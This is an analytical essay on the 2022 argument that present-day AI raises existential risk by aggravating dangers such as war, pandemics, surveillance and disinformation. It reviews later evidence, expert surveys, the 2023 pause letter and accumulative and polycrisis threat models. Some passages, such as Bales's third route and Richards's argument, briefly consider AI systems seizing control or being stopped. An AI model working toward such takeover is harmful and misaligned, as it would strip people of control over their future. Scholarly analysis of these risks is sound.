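The case that AI could aid biological misuse has become less speculative. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than showing that anyone has used AI in this way, and it bears only on the first half of the pathway.

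### Who has gained power?

Some of the best evidence on surveillance comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new products, including commercial ones. Surveillance and the AI industry can therefore strengthen each other under an autocratic government.

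This is stronger evidence for the first half of the surveillance pathway than Feldstein's count of countries, because it measures the technology's effects as well as where governments have installed it. But a fall in local protests is only weak evidence that a government could also survive economic crises, succession disputes and foreign rivals, as a permanent worldwide tyranny would have to.

The evidence on companies is mixed. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment shows that a platform's choice of algorithm can shift its users' political opinions, which gives a private company considerable power. They also found that the algorithm gave less prominence to posts from traditional news media. Yet governments have shown that they can overrule even the leading AI companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to withdraw its two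 most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Money did not reliably buy influence either. In the US midterm elections that November, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favored stronger safety rules did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Both events weaken the case that states can no longer govern AI companies. They are less reassuring about concentrated power in general, because a government that can take a model off the market on short notice has gained power too. Lobbying also happens between elections and largely out of sight, so poor election results don't show that it fails.

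### The carbon figure

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote that training a single language model produces 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and repeated a comparison with 125 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing. They took the figure from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), which estimated 626,155 pounds (about 284,000 kilograms) for an automated search that tried many possible designs for a model. The 2019 paper put a single training run of a model of the same basic type at 192 pounds (87 kilograms), so the figure in the 2022 paper is more than 3,000 times too high for one training run.

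The correction weakens the pathway somewhat, but models have since become vastly larger and hundreds of millions of people use them. Total electricity use is a better guide than any one training run. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. The agency put the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel. Those totals include every use of data centers, from e-mail to video, so AI's own share was smaller. AI contributes to climate change, but even all the emissions from data centers would add little to whatever existential risk climate change poses.

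### What experts expect

The broadest recent attempt to compare such harms is a survey of expert opinion, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts judged 24 risks over the next five years, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, first assuming that organizations and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks, and then assuming they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

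Three of the risks correspond roughly to parts of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument, and all three ranked among the five most severe.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

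The closest match is competitive dynamics, which covers races between companies as well as states. The false information category includes only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation was a separate risk, which 22% of the experts named among their three greatest concerns.

The threshold for "catastrophic" harm in these percentages was much lower than for existential catastrophe. It meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million people is about one in 8,000 of those now alive, and humanity has recovered from far worse. The scale also included some outcomes closer to Ord's definition, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy or lasting authoritarian rule. Because the experts gave one figure for all kinds of catastrophic harm together, nobody can tell how much of the 18% for power centralization reflects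 permanent tyranny and how much reflects financial loss.

The estimates also cover any AI that exists by 2030, including systems far more advanced than those Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in a danger tend to rate it as more probable than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. They contrast their results with forecasting tournaments that gave estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. One of those tournaments counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity.

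## How was the paper received, and who took the idea further?

The paper reached a much larger audience in March 2023, through a campaign about a different kind of AI. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,800 people had signed the letter by the end of the month, and the total later passed 31,000.

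The letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to humanity, "as shown by extensive research". A note to that sentence lists twelve works. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper is third, between Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Those two works both concern systems far more capable than a recommender algorithm.

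Dori-Hacohen was one of four cited researchers who voiced concern about the letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published on 31 March. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she said, referring to climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. She added that some very important risks are not existential and get much less attention. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that a citation means only that researchers endorse the sentence that cites them, not the rest of the letter.

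Even by Tegmark's standard, the citation only partly fits. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expected the AI of the coming decade to make their risk factors worse, so they would probably agree that more capable systems can be dangerous. But they only proposed pathways, and they wanted to separate existential risk from human-level ability, whereas the sentence links the two. Someone who knew the paper only from the note would probably think it was about superintelligence.

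The proposed pause on training larger models also had little to do with most of the paper's pathways. It would have left news feeds, face recognition and GPT-4 itself in operation, and the signatories said explicitly that they did not want to halt AI development in general. The pause fits the arms-race pathway best, because the signatories described the laboratories as locked in an out-of-control race. A pause that bound every important developer might have reduced the pressure to neglect safety, although Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had been more concerned with races between states. The signatories' requests for watermarks to help people recognize synthetic media, and for institutions that could cope with AI's disruption of democracy, suit the paper much better than the pause does.

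Dori-Hacohen also had a practical complaint about Twitter, whose owner, Elon Musk, had signed the letter. The company was about to start charging for access to its research data, and she told Reuters that this had directly affected her laboratory's work on misinformation. If a platform's owner can decide who studies it, outsiders will struggle to find out whether it is doing the damage that she and Bucknall described.

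Dori-Hacohen's position differed from those of the other cited researchers the agency interviewed. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of a well-known critique of large language models, said that some people did not have the privilege of ignoring the harms AI was already doing. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety defended the letter, arguing that unlikely events can be devastating. Dori-Hacohen agreed with Mitchell that present AI deserved more attention, but partly because she thought it contributed to the kind of disaster that worried Hendrycks.

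### Harms that compound

Later writers went further and asked whether the harms of AI could themselves combine into a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024, published in Philosophical Studies in 2025) contrasts two hypotheses. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. In the standard thought experiment, a system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. She cites the 2022 paper and three other works as evidence that not everyone who writes about existential risk from AI holds the decisive view.

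Her argument borrows from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, such as a faulty trading program, and spreads to whatever depends on it. It may grow as it spreads, because other systems build on the faulty output or because the effects return to where they started. For example, a government may watch its citizens more closely, which leads them to resist, and the government then responds with more surveillance. Beyond some threshold, a small disturbance is enough to change the whole system abruptly.

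An example with invented numbers shows why the threshold matters. Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than 10 units, and four AI harms each lower this limit by 1. The limit is then 6, and a shock of 5 does no lasting damage. If the harms also worsen one another, so that each of the six possible pairs lowers the limit by a further 0.5, the limit drops to 3 and the same shock causes a collapse. Nobody knows these numbers for a real society, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting the thresholds to later work. Even a large loss of resilience may be hard to notice before a shock arrives.

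She illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals break into homes through connected mirrors and refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots follow, and people are hard to organize because they have learned to distrust what they see and hear. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with problems at home to respond together.

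Kasirzadeh's account differs from the 2022 paper mainly in what finally causes the catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly describe AI as aggravating dangers that people already feared, such as nuclear war and pandemics, whereas Kasirzadeh describes AI harms that combine and themselves bring down civilization. But the two accounts overlap. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe a general weakening of political decision-making and a vicious circle between polarization and disinformation, and Kasirzadeh's 2040 story reaches its ending only through large wars. Kasirzadeh's main addition is to put feedback between harms at the center of the argument.

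Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, split a similar idea into three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth. The second is that these harms will interact, making their combined effect much worse than the sum of the parts. The third is that this combined effect will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

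The argument depends mostly on the second claim, because the separate harms are far too small to end humanity's prospects. One of Bales's examples, the WannaCry cyberattack, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Bales argues that some harms would damage society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality could produce unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people could buy protection from the harms and so lose interest in preventing them, while disinformation could make it harder for everyone else to agree on what was wrong. Each mechanism is believable, but we can't tell from any of them how large the effect would be.

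Bales sees three routes from this weakened state to catastrophe. Power could become concentrated in a few hands and stay there. People could delegate so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody controlled society's direction. Or AI systems could seize control, which would be easier in a society in disarray. Bales mentions greater vulnerability to pandemics or nuclear war, the main route in the 2022 paper, only in a footnote.

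The first route raises a difficulty for all these accounts. AI is supposed to make both weak government and permanent tyranny more likely, but a government too weak to manage an epidemic seems unlikely to establish a permanent tyranny. Bales answers that some states may weaken while others grow stronger, or that a state may weaken first and so allow an authoritarian coup. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that the same development cannot be evidence for both outcomes in the same country at the same time.

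Bales also assumes that AI will rapidly become more sophisticated and more widespread, and remarks that most people doubt that current AI could cause a catastrophe on this scale. The polycrisis model therefore supports the claim that catastrophe does not require a single rogue superintelligence, but it gives much less support to the claim that systems in use in 2022 were already raising the risk.

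### Pathways without numbers

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hoped others would make their diagram more precise. Of the papers that cite them, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) comes closest to doing so. Chin also thanks Bucknall for discussion and feedback. The paper has separate flowcharts for six dangers, including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, environmental damage and conflict between states. Each flowchart runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the biological case, a developer releases a design tool, an attacker uses it to make and release a pathogen, and people die.

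Chin's flowcharts help show where someone could intervene. A developer could limit what the design tool can do, or a health service could prepare for outbreaks. For conflict between states, Chin concludes that the useful measures are more about managing relations between governments than about AI, which challenges the view that the arms race is mainly a problem of AI policy.

Chin's version of this pathway is also the least precise, because the hazard is a destabilized political environment and almost any event could set off the war. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities to any of the six pathways, so the flowcharts, like the 2022 diagram, lack these numbers. Chin also analyzes the pathways separately, while acknowledging that real risks are interconnected.

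These citations amount to a modest reception. The paper appears in a note to the open letter, in a parenthesis in Kasirzadeh's article and in one sentence of Chin's literature review. None of the three tests or disputes its causal links. Bales covers much of the same ground without citing the paper, and describes Kasirzadeh's work as the related model. The wider idea of AI as an existential risk factor has fared better. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide the systemic risks of AI into "decisive" and "accumulative" ones. They also include a category of "risk amplifiers", such as races between developers, which closely resembles Ord's risk factors. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deserve only part of the credit, since Liu, Lauta and Maas had anticipated them.

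### Does talk of existential risk distract from present harms?

Critics of the open letter accused its organizers of neglecting present harms in favor of imagined ones. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this complaint from newspaper articles, blog posts and a 2023 editorial in Nature. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns the attention of companies and politicians toward the future. As a result, present harms are neglected.

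Swoboda and colleagues found these claims largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the growth and the alarm. Politicians kept working on present problems. For example, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. They grant that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

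This evidence shows that attention to present harms did not collapse, but not how much attention they would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. One of the authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter, although anyone can check their reasoning. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes the worry as one about where resources go, because once people accept human extinction as a real possibility, it dwarfs every other problem.

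The objection is weaker against the 2022 paper than against the letter, because the paper gives people who worry about existential risk a reason to work on present harms. Its argument could still distort priorities among those harms. A biased hiring program can ruin someone's prospects without making nuclear war more likely, and a funder who cared only about existential risk would have little reason to pay to fix it. Dori-Hacohen's remark to Reuters about important risks that are not existential suggests she did not want this effect.

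Some critics of existential-risk talk have used reasoning much like hers. Swoboda and colleagues describe an "argument from human frailty", in which AI becomes dangerous through familiar human failings and could cause a slow-moving disaster by making existing problems worse. Its proponents conclude that there is little need to spend heavily on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow, because society can work on both takeover and the slower harms. The 2022 thesis is compatible with either view of takeover, which helps explain why people on opposite sides of the 2023 dispute could find it useful.

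In another popular argument, Blake Richards and colleagues wrote in the magazine Noema that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips, so humanity would have many chances to stop it. Even if this argument holds for an AI takeover, it offers little reassurance about systems that billions of people already use. Governments can still regulate news feeds, but they can no longer decide whether to let them into society.

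### Could humanity recover?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before and people have rebuilt. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilization, so a local failure can quickly become a global one, as COVID-19 demonstrated. The example supports only half of her case, because the pandemic spread everywhere but did not cause an irreversible collapse. Chin's historical parallel for a gradual loss of control, the "flash crash" of May 2010, has the same weakness. Automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values, but prices rebounded in less than half an hour.

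Grey and Segerie say humanity could generally recover from dangers such as mass unemployment and the failure of democratic institutions under AI-powered disinformation. They also cite research that gives an unrecoverable collapse of civilization an extremely low probability. If that is right, defending the accumulative hypothesis requires explaining why the survivors of a collapse in 2040 could not rebuild, and the story does not include that explanation.

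Most of the 2022 argument doesn't depend on this, because a temporary harm can raise the chance of a permanent catastrophe. Suppose the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and severe polarization doubles it for ten years. That adds about 1 in 1,000 to the total risk, even if trust and cooperation then recover completely. This reasoning doesn't apply to the surveillance pathway, because a repressive regime that eventually falls is not an existential catastrophe.

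A related objection is that Ord's definition of a catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh quotes as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events", seems to exclude a slow accumulation of harms. But the definition doesn't limit how long the causes of that event take to build up. A nuclear war that followed twenty years of rivalry over AI would be as decisive as one that began by accident. In Kasirzadeh's account, gradual erosion also ends with a trigger and a collapse.

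The definition is harder to apply to Bales's first route, in which a small group gradually gains so much power that nobody can remove it. This might happen without any event that a historian could identify. Yet Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and one could arise this way. The two parts of his view are compatible if we take "decisive" to mean that the loss is final, even if nobody notices when it becomes final.
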